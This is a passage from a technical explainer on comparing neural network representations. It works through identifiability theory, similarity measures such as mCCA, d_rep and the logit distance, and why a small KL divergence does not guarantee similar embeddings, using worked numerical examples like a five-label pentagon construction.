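The other example has eight labels and two models with the same embeddings. The models also share the unembeddings of labels 1 to 4, but the second model swaps those of labels 5 and 6, and those of labels 7 and 8. Some inputs clearly belong to one of the first four labels. The rest lie halfway between labels 5 and 6, or halfway between 7 and 8, so both models split the probability equally between those two labels. The KL divergence between the models is about 0.002 in either direction. The mCCA is 1 for the embeddings but 0.67 for the unembeddings.

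This difference would not show up in a comparison of the embeddings alone, or in one that calculated its matrix A from labels 1 to 4. Those labels give the identity matrix, which does relate the two sets of embeddings. The difference appears only when the calculation includes labels 5 to 8.

Nielsen and colleagues show that mCCA can't be repaired by fitting one linear map to the embeddings and another to the unembeddings, then measuring how far the second is from the inverse transpose of the first. Unless the second map is a constant multiple of that inverse transpose, switching to another model in the same identifiability class can make the mismatch arbitrarily large.

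### The PLS-SVD dissimilarity

Their 2025 paper instead compares quantities that involve both sets of vectors. It builds on a statistical method called PLS-SVD, which resembles CCA but maximises covariance instead of correlation. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a pivot label and m other labels. For each input and each model, compute Lᵀf(x), where L again holds the shifted unembeddings. Its entries are the log-ratios log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] for the m labels.
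2. Rescale each entry to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the inputs.
3. Compute the matrix of covariances between the first model's entries and the second model's. Average its m singular values and subtract the result from 1.
4. Repeat the calculation with the roles reversed. Choose a pivot input and m other inputs, put the differences between their embeddings and the pivot's into a matrix N, and compare Nᵀg(y) between the models across the labels. The dissimilarity is the larger of the two results.

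The rescaling in step 2 treats each entry separately, while CCA also removes correlations between entries. A perfect score is therefore harder to reach than with CCA. It requires a rotation or reflection that turns one model's rescaled vectors into the other's.

The wide and tall networks have identical log-ratios, so their dissimilarity is 0. Nielsen and colleagues prove that, for fixed labels and inputs, replacing a model with a linearly equivalent one never changes the dissimilarity.

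Like mCCA, however, the measure ignores too much. If we double every embedding and leave the unembeddings alone, all the log-ratios double, but the rescaling in step 2 removes the factor of two, so the dissimilarity is still 0. The labels keep their order, but the logits of photograph a become 4, 2 and −6, and the probability of "cat" rises from 0.73 to 0.88.

### The linear identifiability dissimilarity

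The dissimilarity d_rep, from the 2026 paper, comes straight from the theorem. Equal distributions imply f(x) = A f′(x), where every suitable choice of labels gives the same matrix A. So take each choice in turn, compute its matrix, and see how far the equation is from holding:

d_rep² = the average of ‖f(x) − A_J f′(x)‖² over all pivots, all sets J of m other labels, and all inputs, where A_J = L_J⁻ᵀ L′_Jᵀ.

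The unembeddings enter d_rep through L_J and L′_J, and the average covers all labels, so d_rep detects the swapped labels in the eight-label example. Nielsen and colleagues prove that d_rep is zero exactly when the two models are linearly equivalent. The definition requires every L_J to be invertible, a condition they call general position, which is stricter than diversity.

The number of label sets grows quickly. With 100 labels and a width of 50, there are about 5 × 10²⁸ sets for each pivot. In experiments on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Nielsen and colleagues used every pivot but drew only 200 random sets for each.

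The three-label classifier has only one set per pivot, and all three pivots give the same A. The engineer's second network had the same unembeddings as the first, so A is the identity. For photograph a, the two embeddings were (2, 1) and (1.94, 0.50), so d_rep on this one input is 0.50.

If we multiply the first network's embeddings by 10 and divide its unembeddings by 10, its predictions stay the same. The matrix L_J shrinks by a factor of 10, so A_J and the difference f(x) − A_J f′(x) both grow by a factor of 10, and d_rep rises from 0.50 to 5.0. If we rescale the second network this way instead, A_J shrinks by the same factor that f′(x) grows, so d_rep does not change.

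Applying any invertible matrix B to the second model's embeddings, with the matching change to its unembeddings, also leaves d_rep unchanged. Applying B to the first model instead multiplies every difference vector by B. This is certain to preserve the value of d_rep only if B is a rotation or reflection, although a value of zero always stays zero. Linear regression has a similar asymmetry. According to Kornblith and colleagues' table of invariances, linear maps of the predictors don't affect the share of variance that a regression explains, but linear maps of the variables to be predicted can.

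Nielsen and colleagues raise this issue about their bound on the error left after regressing one model's unembeddings on the other's. They remark that this bound "is not invariant to model reparametrizations", while canonical correlations are invariant. Their theorems about d_rep still hold after rescaling. Their upper bound on d_rep contains the first model's smallest singular value, which shrinks by the same factor of 10, so the bound grows along with d_rep.

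Values of d_rep are therefore comparable only when the first model is fixed. For example, d_rep can be used to rank several copies of one network by how well each matches the original. But if one pair of networks has a value of 5 and an unrelated pair has a value of 0.5, we can't tell from those values which pair is more alike. Swapping the two models in a pair can also change the value. Dividing d_rep by the typical length of the first model's embeddings would remove the factor of 10, but a stretch like the one that made the wide network would still affect the result.

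Multiplying each difference f(x) − A_J f′(x) by L_Jᵀ before taking its length fixes the problem completely. The product is L_Jᵀ f(x) − L′_Jᵀ f′(x), the difference between the two models' log-ratios, and rescaling either model leaves it unchanged. Nielsen and colleagues show that the average squared length of these products, times a constant, is the squared logit distance, the mean squared difference between the models' centred logits. For photograph a, the logit distance is 0.75 whatever the scale of the first network. But this version of d_rep is a distance between two distributions, and one can compute it without the embeddings.

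### What such a measure can depend on

Among diverse models of a fixed width, every measure that meets the criterion depends only on the two models' distributions. This is an inference from the theorem, and it goes a step further than the results of Nielsen and colleagues. A measure that meets the criterion keeps its value whenever we replace either model with a linearly equivalent one. Any two of these models with the same distribution are linearly equivalent, so the measure must give the same value for all pairs of models that have the same pair of distributions.

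The mCCA of the embeddings is an example. The logits are a linear function of the embeddings, and for a diverse model one can recover the embeddings from the logits up to a linear map. The two models' centred logits therefore have the same m canonical correlations as their embeddings. Someone who could query both models for the log-probabilities of all labels could compute the mCCA of their last layers without access to their internals.

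A defender of the criterion can accept this. Identifiability means that the distribution determines the last layer up to a linear map, so a sound measure of the last layer should need only the distribution. Such a measure can still be informative. KL divergence also depends only on the two distributions, but it gives little weight to improbable labels, while canonical correlations use the log-probabilities of all labels. In practice, we want to know whether a linear map connects the two sets of embeddings, and mCCA shows this while KL may not.

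A critic will reply that this changes the subject from representations to outputs. Klabunde and colleagues distinguish representational from functional similarity, but at the last layer of a diverse model, a measure that meets the criterion compares outputs, just as a functional measure does. The question of whether similar outputs imply similar representations then becomes whether distributions that are close under one distance are also close under another. Training also produces regularities that the distribution does not determine, such as the stable angles that Moschella and colleagues found or the stable directions of greatest variance in Kornblith's plots, and only a measure that violates the criterion can detect them.

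The critic's case is stronger for models that are not diverse, such as the ten-class classifier of width 512. For such models, Premise 2 implies that a measure should ignore any change in the directions that do not affect the predictions, including a nonlinear scrambling that no change of weights could undo. Such a measure could give two networks a perfect score even if the engineer's probe failed on the second.

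## Step three: see why a small KL divergence is not enough

A small KL divergence means that two networks mostly agree about the labels that are likely to occur. It restricts the embeddings much less, because even a large relative disagreement about an unlikely label hardly changes the divergence, as we saw with the label "ship".

The equations that gave us the embedding f(x) in step one don't weight log-probabilities by probability, so they treat the log-ratio of an unlikely label just like that of a likely one.

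We can see the effect by moving the embedding of photograph a in the three-label classifier, with the unembeddings held fixed.

| Embedding | Logits (cat, dog, ship) | Probabilities | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the original | 2, 1, −3 | 0.727, 0.268, 0.005 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 4, 3, −7 | 0.731, 0.269, 0.00001 | 0.025 |
| (4, −1) | 4, −1, −3 | 0.992, 0.007, 0.001 | 0.77 |

Both changes move the embedding by the same distance, 2.83, but the move to (4, −1) gives a KL divergence about 30 times as large because it changes the balance between the two plausible labels, cat and dog. The move to (4, 3) raises the logits of both equally, so it affects only how unlikely "ship" is.

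For a small change d in the embedding, the KL divergence is approximately

½ · Var[d·g(y)],

where the variance is over labels y drawn from the network's own predictions for that input. If one label has nearly all the probability, this variance is close to zero in every direction. If r labels share nearly all of it, the differences between their unembeddings span at most r − 1 dimensions, and small changes in the remaining directions have almost no effect on the KL divergence.

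Training also does little to correct such differences. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to one of the second network's logits is p′(y|x) − p(y|x), which is tiny when both networks assign the label a very low probability.

A linear map might account for a change to a single embedding. To show that two representations really differ, we need changes across many inputs that no matrix can undo. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) point out that changes to near-zero probabilities can correspond to large and even nonlinear changes in the representations. They had already constructed such a case in their 2025 paper.

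### Theorem 3.1

The 2025 theorem concerns models with at least m + 1 labels. For any ε > 0, there are two such models whose KL divergence is at most ε and whose embeddings are not close to linearly equivalent. Nielsen and colleagues prove this by constructing a sequence of pairs of models in which the KL divergence tends to zero while the embeddings stay fixed. The error of the best linear regression from one set of embeddings to the other therefore stays at the same positive value.

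Their main construction has four steps:

1. Take a diverse model whose unembeddings all have the same length ρ and point in different directions. Place each embedding so that its angle to one unembedding is smaller than its angle to any other. That label is then the model's top prediction for the input.
2. Make a second model by permuting the unembeddings, so that each label takes over a direction that belonged to some label in the first model.
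3. Move the embeddings along with them. Each input keeps its embedding's length and its angle to the unembedding of its top label, so the clusters of embeddings change places.
4. Increase ρ in both models and leave everything else alone.

The top predictions agree throughout, but the order of the other labels changes. The log-ratios between the models grow in proportion to ρ, but the probabilities that multiply these log-ratios in the KL divergence shrink exponentially, so the products tend to zero.

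The permutation must be one that no linear map can reproduce. Our three-label classifier has too few labels for this. If its unembeddings formed an equilateral triangle with one embedding at each corner, every permutation of the corners would be a rotation or a reflection, and the mCCA would stay at 1. The construction above therefore needs at least m + 2 labels, and Nielsen and colleagues use a different construction for exactly m + 1.

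### Five labels on a pentagon

The smallest example with a fully symmetrical layout and an mCCA of exactly zero uses five labels, numbered 0 to 4, in two dimensions. There are five equally common kinds of photograph, one for each label. In the first network, the unembedding of label i has length ρ and points at an angle of 72i degrees. Photographs of kind i have an embedding of length 1 at the same angle.

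In the second network, both vectors sit at 144i degrees instead. Going round the circle, the first network has the labels in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and the second has them in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. For a photograph of kind 0 and ρ = 6, the predictions are:

| Label | Angle in network 1 | Angle in network 2 | Probability in network 1 | Probability in network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 0.969 | 0.969 |
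| 1 | 72° | 144° | 0.015 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 144° | 288° | 0.00002 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 216° | 72° | 0.00002 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 288° | 216° | 0.015 | 0.00002 |

Both networks choose label 0 with the same confidence. But the two labels nearest to it in the first network are the farthest from it in the second, and vice versa. The same happens for every other kind of photograph.

The KL divergence has a simple formula here. The logit of a near label is ρ cos 72°, or 0.309ρ, and that of a far label is ρ cos 144°, or −0.809ρ. The log-ratio between the networks is therefore 1.118ρ for each label that was near in the first network, −1.118ρ for each label that was far, and 0 for the top label. Since there are two of each,

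KL = 2.236 ρ (p_near − p_far),

where p_near and p_far are the probabilities of one near label and one far label in the first network. For large ρ, p_near is about exp(−0.69ρ), so it shrinks much faster than ρ grows. The symmetry of the example makes the KL divergence the same in both directions, and averaging the two directions would not help.

The embeddings do not change with ρ, so neither does the mCCA. Every coordinate has mean zero, so the covariance between a coordinate of the first network's embeddings and a coordinate of the second's is the average of their products. For the two first coordinates, the products cos(72i°) · cos(144i°) are 1 for i = 0 and −0.25 for each of the other four kinds, so their average is 0. The other three covariances are also 0. Both canonical correlations are therefore 0, and so is the mCCA. Linear regression from one network's embeddings to the other's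 can do no better than guessing the average embedding every time.

In Nielsen and colleagues' own simulation, the representations are also two-dimensional and the unembeddings are evenly spaced on a circle. But they sampled many embeddings around each unembedding instead of placing them all exactly on it. Their results closely resemble those for the pentagon:

| ρ | Top probability, pentagon | KL, pentagon | mCCA, pentagon | KL, Nielsen and colleagues | mCCA, Nielsen and colleagues |
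|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.793 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.969 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.996 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.9995 | 0.0067 | 0 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.99994 | 0.0011 | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.999992 | 0.00016 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

In the simulation, the KL divergence fell by almost four orders of magnitude while the mCCA never rose above 0.001. The PLS-SVD dissimilarity of the embeddings stayed above 0.999, where 1 means no similarity. The logit distance between the pentagon networks grew from 6.7 to 40 over the same range of ρ.

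This is a problem for the engineer's probe. Suppose photographs of kinds 0 and 1 show indoor scenes and the other three kinds show outdoor scenes. In the first network, kinds 0 and 1 are neighbours on the circle, so a straight line separates them from the rest and a linear probe can classify every photograph correctly. In the second network, kind 3 lies between them and no straight line separates them from the rest, so even a new linear probe trained on that network would get at least one kind wrong. Its accuracy would be at most 80%, while answering "outdoors" for every photograph would score 60%.

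The matrix test from step one detects the difference. With label 0 as the pivot, labels 1 and 4 give A = diag(2.62, 0.62), while labels 2 and 3 give A = diag(0.38, −1.62). If the networks had equal distributions, the two matrices would be the same. The length ρ cancels out of both matrices, so they differ by the same amount whether the KL divergence is 0.00016 or 0.65.

### Equal losses and different embeddings

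Researchers who study representational similarity usually train each network on data and compare the networks afterwards. They know each network's loss but may never compute a KL divergence between the two. Corollary 3.2 of the 2025 paper covers this case. If each distinct input in the dataset has only one label, and there are again at least m + 1 labels in total, two models can both have cross-entropy losses as close to zero as we like, and even equal, while their embeddings remain far from linearly equivalent.

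The pentagon networks are an example, if each photograph's correct label is the number of its kind. The loss is then minus the logarithm of the top probability, which is always the same in both networks. The loss falls from 0.23 at ρ = 3 to 0.0005 at ρ = 12. Losses and accuracies alone would show no difference between the networks.

The problem first came up in *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability*, a NeurIPS 2024 workshop paper by Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi. They asked whether the linear identifiability theorem could explain why separately trained networks often have similar representations, and they identified two obstacles. First, networks trained from different initial weights rarely have exactly equal likelihoods, so Nielsen et al. described how far two representations depart from a linear relation in terms of the difference in log-likelihoods.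 Second, networks with similar, nearly optimal losses can have very different representations, which they attributed to "an underappreciated difference between loss and likelihood".

The cross-entropy loss on an input depends only on the probability of the correct label, but the theorem requires the two models to agree on the probability of every label. When the correct label gets a probability of 0.9995, the other labels share the remaining 0.0005, and the loss is the same however they divide it. This difference between the loss and the theorem's requirement is easy to miss because cross-entropy is often called the negative log-likelihood.

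The loss can approach zero only under the assumption that each input has one label. If the same picture appeared in the dataset once as "cat" and once as "dog", the best model would give each label a probability of one half, and its average loss on that picture would be 0.69. Having to match these probabilities would also restrict the model's embedding a little more.

### How much confidence the construction needs

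Theorem 3.1 proves that such pairs of models exist, but not that training would ever find one, as Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge. However, some of the classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10 did arrange their label clusters in different orders. The theorem also allows f and g to be networks of any size, so it does not establish that a given architecture could represent both models in a pair.

The pentagon construction also gives a small KL divergence only when the models are very confident. At ρ = 3, the pentagon networks give their top label a probability of 0.79, and their KL divergence is 0.65, which is not small. To lower it to 0.019, the value for the engineer's networks on photograph a, ρ must be about 10.3, which raises the top probability to 0.998. The engineer's networks gave "cat" only 0.73 and 0.80, so the pentagon construction would not explain a difference between their embeddings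 for that photograph. Those embeddings could still be quite different, as the move to (4, 3) showed.

Lengthening the embeddings instead of the unembeddings would have the same effect, because the logits depend only on their product. We therefore need to check how small a network's probabilities get, not just whether its unembeddings are short. In step five, we consider what a given KL divergence can guarantee when all the probabilities stay above a positive lower bound.

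### Does next-token prediction resemble the pentagon?

After most passages of text, a language model gives nearly all its probability to a small fraction of its vocabulary. Nielsen and colleagues mention this as a reason language models might have the same problem as confident image classifiers. By the variance formula, if ten tokens share almost all the probability after some passage, they restrict small changes to that passage's embedding in at most nine of the smallest GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Any restriction in the other 759 comes from unlikely tokens.

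Unlikely tokens can still matter when there are enough of them. If the 50,000 or so remaining tokens have a total probability of 5%, the KL divergence gives a weight of 0.05 to any difference in how the two models divide it among those tokens. That weight is far larger than the weight of the four unlikely labels in the pentagon at large ρ.

A more important difference is that text is often ambiguous, and ambiguous inputs restrict how a model can arrange its labels. Suppose we add a photograph to the pentagon example, and the first network assigns equal probability to labels 0 and 1. The photograph's embedding lies halfway between them, at 36 degrees. In the second network, label 3 is between labels 0 and 1, so any embedding that gives both of them positive logits gives label 3 a higher logit.

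The second network therefore can't match this prediction, whatever embedding it uses and however large ρ is. At best, it gives labels 0 and 1 a probability of 0.22 each, for a KL divergence of 0.82. If one photograph in ten were ambiguous in this way, the average KL divergence would be at least 0.08, so a smaller value would rule out this particular rearrangement.

Even on ambiguous inputs, two models can make nearly the same predictions and still have different representations. In the eight-label example from step two, the second model swaps only labels that are tied on the ambiguous inputs, so its predictions hardly change. A language model also has hundreds of dimensions, which allow many more combinations of tokens to tie for first place than a flat circle does. Two language models could therefore agree on many ambiguous predictions and still arrange other tokens differently.

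Corollary 3.2 applies less directly to language models than to classifiers. It assumes one label per input, which is nearly true of the training text, because a long passage usually occurs only once and so has a single next token. But a model could reach a loss near zero on that text only by memorising it. On new text, even a perfect model would often have to spread its probability over several possible next tokens, so its loss would stay well above zero. Theorem 3.1 is therefore the relevant result for two good language models, since it compares their distributions with each other and does not require either loss to be small.

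### The same weakness for unlikely inputs

KL divergence also gives little weight to unlikely inputs, which can hide differences in behaviour as well as in representation. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) introduced the term ε-non-identifiability for this problem in *Position*. A property of a distribution p is ε-non-identifiable if some distribution q with KL(p‖q) ≤ ε lacks it. Here p and q are distributions over whole sequences of tokens, so a rare prompt gets little weight, just as a rare label does in the pentagon.

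Their example is in-context learning, in which a language model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Xie and colleagues proved in 2022 that a model gives the right answer, given enough examples, if it exactly matches an idealised distribution of text, a mixture of hidden Markov models. Hidden Markov models move between unobserved states and emit a token at each step. Reizinger and colleagues proved that for every ε > 0, once the prompt contains enough examples, some distribution within ε of the original in KL divergence gives a wrong answer. This is possible because a particular prompt of that length is so improbable that changing the answer to it barely affects the KL divergence.

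They also trained small transformers on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Prompts such as "abaa" never occur in this language, so the test loss does not depend on how a model completes them. After ordinary training, an average of 43.7% of the completed strings over 20 runs had equal numbers of a's and b's, compared with none before training. They then trained two more models with an extra loss term that encouraged equal numbers in one and discouraged them in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but completed the unfamiliar prompts very differently.

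The 43.7% figure is a reason to interpret Theorem 3.1 cautiously. Ordinary training often produced models that balanced those strings, although the loss did not reward them for it. Training might likewise favour certain arrangements of the embeddings, even though a small KL divergence does not guarantee them. Producing the two models that behaved differently required an extra loss term, but ordinary training with different random seeds produced CIFAR-10 classifiers with different cluster orders.

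Nielsen and colleagues describe their theorem as a case of ε-non-identifiability for learned representations. They add that the problem occurs with KL divergence but not with the LLV distance, which they built from differences in log-probabilities. In their simulation, the LLV distance stayed at about 1.32 for every value of ρ.

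## Step four: measure closeness by log-probabilities instead

Two other distances leave out the probability weights that make KL divergence insensitive to unlikely labels. Nielsen and colleagues introduced the log-likelihood variance (LLV) distance in 2025 and studied the simpler logit distance in 2026. For each distance, they proved a limit on how much two models' representations can differ when the models are close by that distance.

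### A linear map plus an error

In step one, we solved m equations in the log-ratios to find the embedding. We can do the same when two models have different distributions, but the equations hold only up to an error. Lemma 4.1 of the 2025 paper gives a formula for that error.

Choose a pivot label y₀ and m other labels. For each label y_i, the log-ratio log [p(y_i|x) / p(y₀|x)] varies from input to input. Let s_i be its standard deviation in the first model and s′_i its standard deviation in the second. Divide each log-ratio by its standard deviation, and let e_i(x) be the difference between the two models:

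e_i(x) = log [p(y_i|x) / p(y₀|x)] / s_i − log [p′(y_i|x) / p′(y₀|x)] / s′_i.

If D and D′ are the diagonal matrices of these standard deviations, then

f(x) = Ã f′(x) + L⁻ᵀ D e(x), where Ã = L⁻ᵀ D D′⁻¹ L′ᵀ.

The lemma follows by rearrangement. The log-ratios of the first model are Lᵀf(x), so dividing them by their standard deviations gives D⁻¹Lᵀf(x). By the definition of e(x), this equals D′⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x) + e(x), and multiplying both sides on the left by L⁻ᵀD isolates f(x). If the distributions are equal, e(x) is zero and Ã is the matrix A from step one.

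Suppose the engineer's two networks have the same unembeddings and differ only in their embeddings of photograph a, with the embeddings of b, c and d unchanged. With ship as the pivot, the log-ratios of cat have a standard deviation of 3.54 in the first network and 3.32 in the second. For dog, the values are 3.54 and 3.26. The map Ã takes the second network's embedding of photograph a, (1.94, 0.50), to (2.04, 0.58). The first network's embedding of a is (2, 1), so the error is (−0.04, 0.42).

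The embeddings can be linearly related even when the error e(x) is large. If e(x) is the same for every input, they differ only by a matrix and a constant shift. The relationship depends on how much e(x) varies across inputs, and Nielsen and colleagues built their distance from that variation.

### The LLV distance

The LLV distance is the largest of four terms:

- **t₁ compares the models label by label.** Take a label's log-probability in each model and divide it by that model's standard deviation for the label, as above. Subtract one result from the other, and compute the standard deviation of the difference across inputs. Repeat this with the pivot's log-probability in place of the label's, keeping the same divisors. The term t₁ is the largest value that any label produces.
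- **t₂ compares them input by input.** It exchanges the roles of inputs and labels. It uses a pivot input x₀, and its standard deviations run over the labels, with equal weight for each.
- **t₃ compares the divisors in t₁.** It is the largest difference between the two models' standard deviations for the same label.
- **t₄ compares the divisors in t₂** in the same way.

Writing s(y) for the standard deviation that belongs to label y, and SD for a standard deviation across inputs, the first term is

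t₁ = max over y of { SD[log p(y|x)/s(y) − log p′(y|x)/s′(y)], SD[log p(y₀|x)/s(y) − log p′(y₀|x)/s′(y)] },

and the distance is

d_LLV = max { t₁, t₂, λt₃, λt₄ }.

The terms t₁ and t₂ are enough to bound the difference between representations. The other two terms make d_LLV a metric, which means it is zero only for equal distributions, has the same value in both directions and satisfies the triangle inequality. λ can be any positive number. Nielsen and colleagues set it to 0.00001 in their experiments, so t₁ and t₂ determined the result.

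Computing the distance requires choosing a pivot label, a label to leave out, a set of inputs and a pivot input. The distance depends on these choices unless the distributions are equal. A choice is valid only if none of the divisors is zero, which rules out models that give the same prediction for every input and models that always give two of the labels equal probability. Since the theorem below holds for every valid choice, Nielsen and colleagues sampled possible sets and kept the ones that gave the smallest distance.

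For the pentagon networks from step three, t₁ and t₂ are exactly 1 for any choice of labels and inputs. The length ρ multiplies both the log-ratios and their standard deviations, so it cancels, and the distance does not shrink with the KL divergence.

### What a small LLV distance guarantees

Theorem 4.7 bounds the PLS-SVD dissimilarity from step two, which compares two models' rescaled log-ratios and runs from 0 to 1. If d_LLV is at most ε, the dissimilarity is at most 2mε.

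The theorem requires the matrices L, L′, N and N′ to be invertible for all labels and inputs in the chosen sets. The covariance matrices of the log-ratios must also be invertible, including the one between the two models. The pentagon networks fail this last condition because their embeddings have no covariance.

Since the dissimilarity never exceeds 1, the theorem is informative only if ε is below 1/(2m). This threshold is 0.25 for two-dimensional representations, 0.01 for 50 dimensions and about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. Nielsen and colleagues trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10 with m = 2. The LLV distance between them was about 1.55, far too large for the bound to be informative.

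Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and conjecture that a tighter one exists, possibly a non-linear one. In fact, a short argument replaces 2mε with 2ε², whatever the width:

1. After rescaling, every log-ratio has a variance of 1. The covariance of two such variables is 1 minus half the variance of their difference.
2. The difference between the two models' rescaled log-ratios for one label is e_i(x). It consists of one part for the label and one for the pivot, and each part has a standard deviation of at most ε. The standard deviation of e_i(x) is therefore at most 2ε, and its variance at most 4ε².
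3. Each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix between the models is then at least 1 − 2ε².
4. The singular values of a square matrix always add up to at least the sum of its diagonal entries. Their average is therefore at least 1 − 2ε², and the dissimilarity is 1 minus that average.

The same steps work with inputs and labels exchanged. This bound is informative whenever ε is below 0.71, even for a model with 768 dimensions, and it doesn't need the covariance matrices to be invertible. But it is still uninformative for the pentagon pair and the CIFAR-10 classifiers, whose distances are 1 and 1.55.

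### The logit distance

For each input, the logit distance compares the vectors u(x) and u′(x) of the two models' centred logits:

d_logit² = the average over inputs of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖².

We can compute centred logits from the probabilities alone, by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting their average over all labels. The result depends only on the ratios between probabilities. For one input, the squared distance between the two models' centred logits is the sum over all pairs of labels of the squared difference between the models' log-ratios, divided by the number of labels k.

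For photograph a, the engineer's networks give:

| Pair of labels | Log-ratio, network 1 | Log-ratio, network 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 1 | 1.44 | 0.19 |
| cat and ship | 5 | 4.38 | 0.38 |
| dog and ship | 4 | 2.94 | 1.11 |

The squared differences add up to 1.69. Dividing by 3 gives 0.56, whose square root is the 0.75 from step two. The two pairs that include "ship" account for 89% of the total, although both networks give "ship" a probability of 1% or less.

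Statisticians call this quantity the Aitchison distance and use it for compositional data, which consist of parts of a whole, such as the percentages of different minerals in a rock. Nielsen and colleagues show that, for a given input, the squared difference between two models' centred logits equals the squared Aitchison distance between their probabilities.

The logit distance is also a metric on model distributions, although it can be infinite if some probabilities come arbitrarily close to zero. By the triangle inequality, if two networks are each within a distance of 1 of a third, they are within 2 of each other. KL divergence doesn't satisfy this inequality. A small logit distance implies a small KL divergence, because the KL divergence is never more than half the squared logit distance. For photograph a, that limit is 0.28 and the KL divergence is 0.019.

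### From the logit distance to mCCA

Nielsen and colleagues prove that

mCCA ≥ 1 − d_logit² / (m μ_m),

where μ_m is the m-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's logits. A model with m-dimensional representations has at most m non-zero eigenvalues, so μ_m measures how much the logits vary in their least variable direction. The bound holds for the embeddings and also for the unembeddings. It requires the embeddings and unembeddings of both models to vary in all m dimensions.

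For the embeddings, the idea of the proof is as follows.

1. **Fit one model to the other.** Subtract the means from both sets of embeddings, which can only reduce the logit distance. Then find the matrix that best predicts f(x) from f′(x), and call what is left over the residual. By the usual property of least squares, the residual is uncorrelated with f′(x).
2. **Split the logit distance.** The difference in logits has one part that comes from the residual and another that is a linear function of f′(x). These parts are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up. The part from the residual can therefore be no larger than d_logit².
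3. **Bring in the canonical correlations.** If c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ … ≥ c_m are the canonical correlations, the residual contains a share 1 − c_i² of the variance in the i-th canonical direction.
4. **Find the smallest possible effect on the logits.** A poor fit in some direction affects the logits least if they hardly vary in that direction. The effect is therefore smallest when the lowest correlation goes with the smallest eigenvalue, the next lowest with the next smallest, and so on. A standard inequality about traces, due to von Neumann, turns this into (1 − c₁²)μ₁ + … + (1 − c_m²)μ_m ≤ d_logit².
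5. **Simplify.** Replace every eigenvalue with the smallest one, μ_m, and use the fact that c_i is at least c_i². Rearranging and dividing by m gives the theorem.

We can apply this to the pentagon networks. Their logits differ by 1.118ρ for every label except the top one, so the logit distance is √5·ρ, or 2.24ρ. Both non-zero eigenvalues of the logit covariance are 1.25ρ². The bound is

1 − 5ρ² / (2 × 1.25ρ²) = −1

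for every ρ. As mCCA can't be negative, this bound gives no information, which is correct for a pair whose mCCA is 0.

Suppose another network had a logit distance of 1 from the first pentagon network at ρ = 3. The eigenvalues are then 11.25, and the theorem guarantees an mCCA of at least 1 − 1/22.5, or about 0.96. At ρ = 18, the same logit distance would guarantee 0.999. A logit distance is therefore informative only relative to how widely the logits vary.

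The bound can be weak if the logits vary much more in some directions than in others. If the eigenvalues are equal, the bound is above zero as long as the squared logit distance is smaller than the total variance of the logits. If m is 768 and the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i, the squared distance has to be below 14% of the total variance. If the eigenvalues instead fall as 1/i², it has to be below 0.08%.

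In such cases the inequality from step 4 of the proof is more useful than the theorem. If two eigenvalues are 100 and 1 and the squared logit distance is 2, the theorem guarantees only that mCCA is at least 0. The inequality shows that the larger canonical correlation is at least 0.99, so mCCA is at least about 0.5.

A large logit distance does not show that two representations differ. Doubling all the embeddings of the first pentagon network makes the network more confident, but the old and new embeddings still have an mCCA of 1. The squared logit distance between the two versions is 2.5ρ², and the bound is 0.

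We can correct for differences in confidence by rescaling the second model's logits. Multiplying them all by a constant is the same as multiplying the model's embeddings by that constant, which does not affect mCCA. The theorem therefore still holds if we first choose the constant that brings the second model's logits closest to the first model's. In this example the constant is ½, which reduces the distance to zero and raises the bound to 1. For the original pentagon pair, no constant raises the bound above 0.

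Anyone who has all the logits of both models can compute the mCCA directly, as in step two, and get a more accurate answer than any bound gives. The theorem is more useful for its implications for training and theory. A procedure that makes the logit distance small enough must also make the embeddings nearly linearly related.

### From the logit distance to d_rep

Unlike mCCA, the dissimilarity d_rep also detects when the linear maps of the embeddings and unembeddings do not match. Nielsen and colleagues prove that

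d_rep ≤ √(2m/(k − 1)) · d_logit / σ_min,

where σ_min is the smallest singular value of any of the first model's matrices L_J. There is one such matrix for each choice of a pivot and a set J of m other labels.

As in step two, multiplying f(x) − A_J f′(x) by L_Jᵀ gives the vector of differences between the models' log-ratios. Multiplying by L_Jᵀ scales a vector's length by at least the smallest singular value, σ_min, so f(x) − A_J f′(x) is at most 1/σ_min times as long as the vector of log-ratio differences. Averaged over all pivots and label sets, the squared length of the vector of log-ratio differences is 2m/(k − 1) times the squared logit distance for that input. Averaging over inputs and taking the square root completes the proof.

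For photograph a, the factor √(2m/(k − 1)) is √2. The three matrices L_J have smallest singular values of 1, 1.30 and 1.30, so σ_min is 1. The upper bound is √2 × 0.75, or 1.06, about twice the actual value of 0.50. Using the largest singular value instead of the smallest gives a lower bound of 0.35.

For the pentagon pair, σ_min is 0.61ρ and the factor is 1, so the upper bound is 3.7 for every ρ. The embeddings have length 1, so a bound this large allows them to be completely different.

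### General position

The bound on d_rep applies to models in general position, which means that the shifted unembeddings are linearly independent for every choice of a pivot and m other labels. In two dimensions, this means that no three unembeddings lie on one line, whereas the diversity condition only requires that they do not all lie on one line. The embeddings must also span the space, as in the diversity condition.

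Nielsen and colleagues note that random vectors in high dimensions satisfy the assumption with high probability, but a model can satisfy it and still have a very small σ_min. For example, two spellings of one word might have almost the same unembedding. Any L_J that includes both then has two nearly equal columns, so its smallest singular value is at most the distance between the two unembeddings divided by √2. One such pair in a vocabulary of 50,000 can make the bound useless, even if the two models otherwise match well. The mCCA bound does not have this problem, because μ_m depends on all the labels together.

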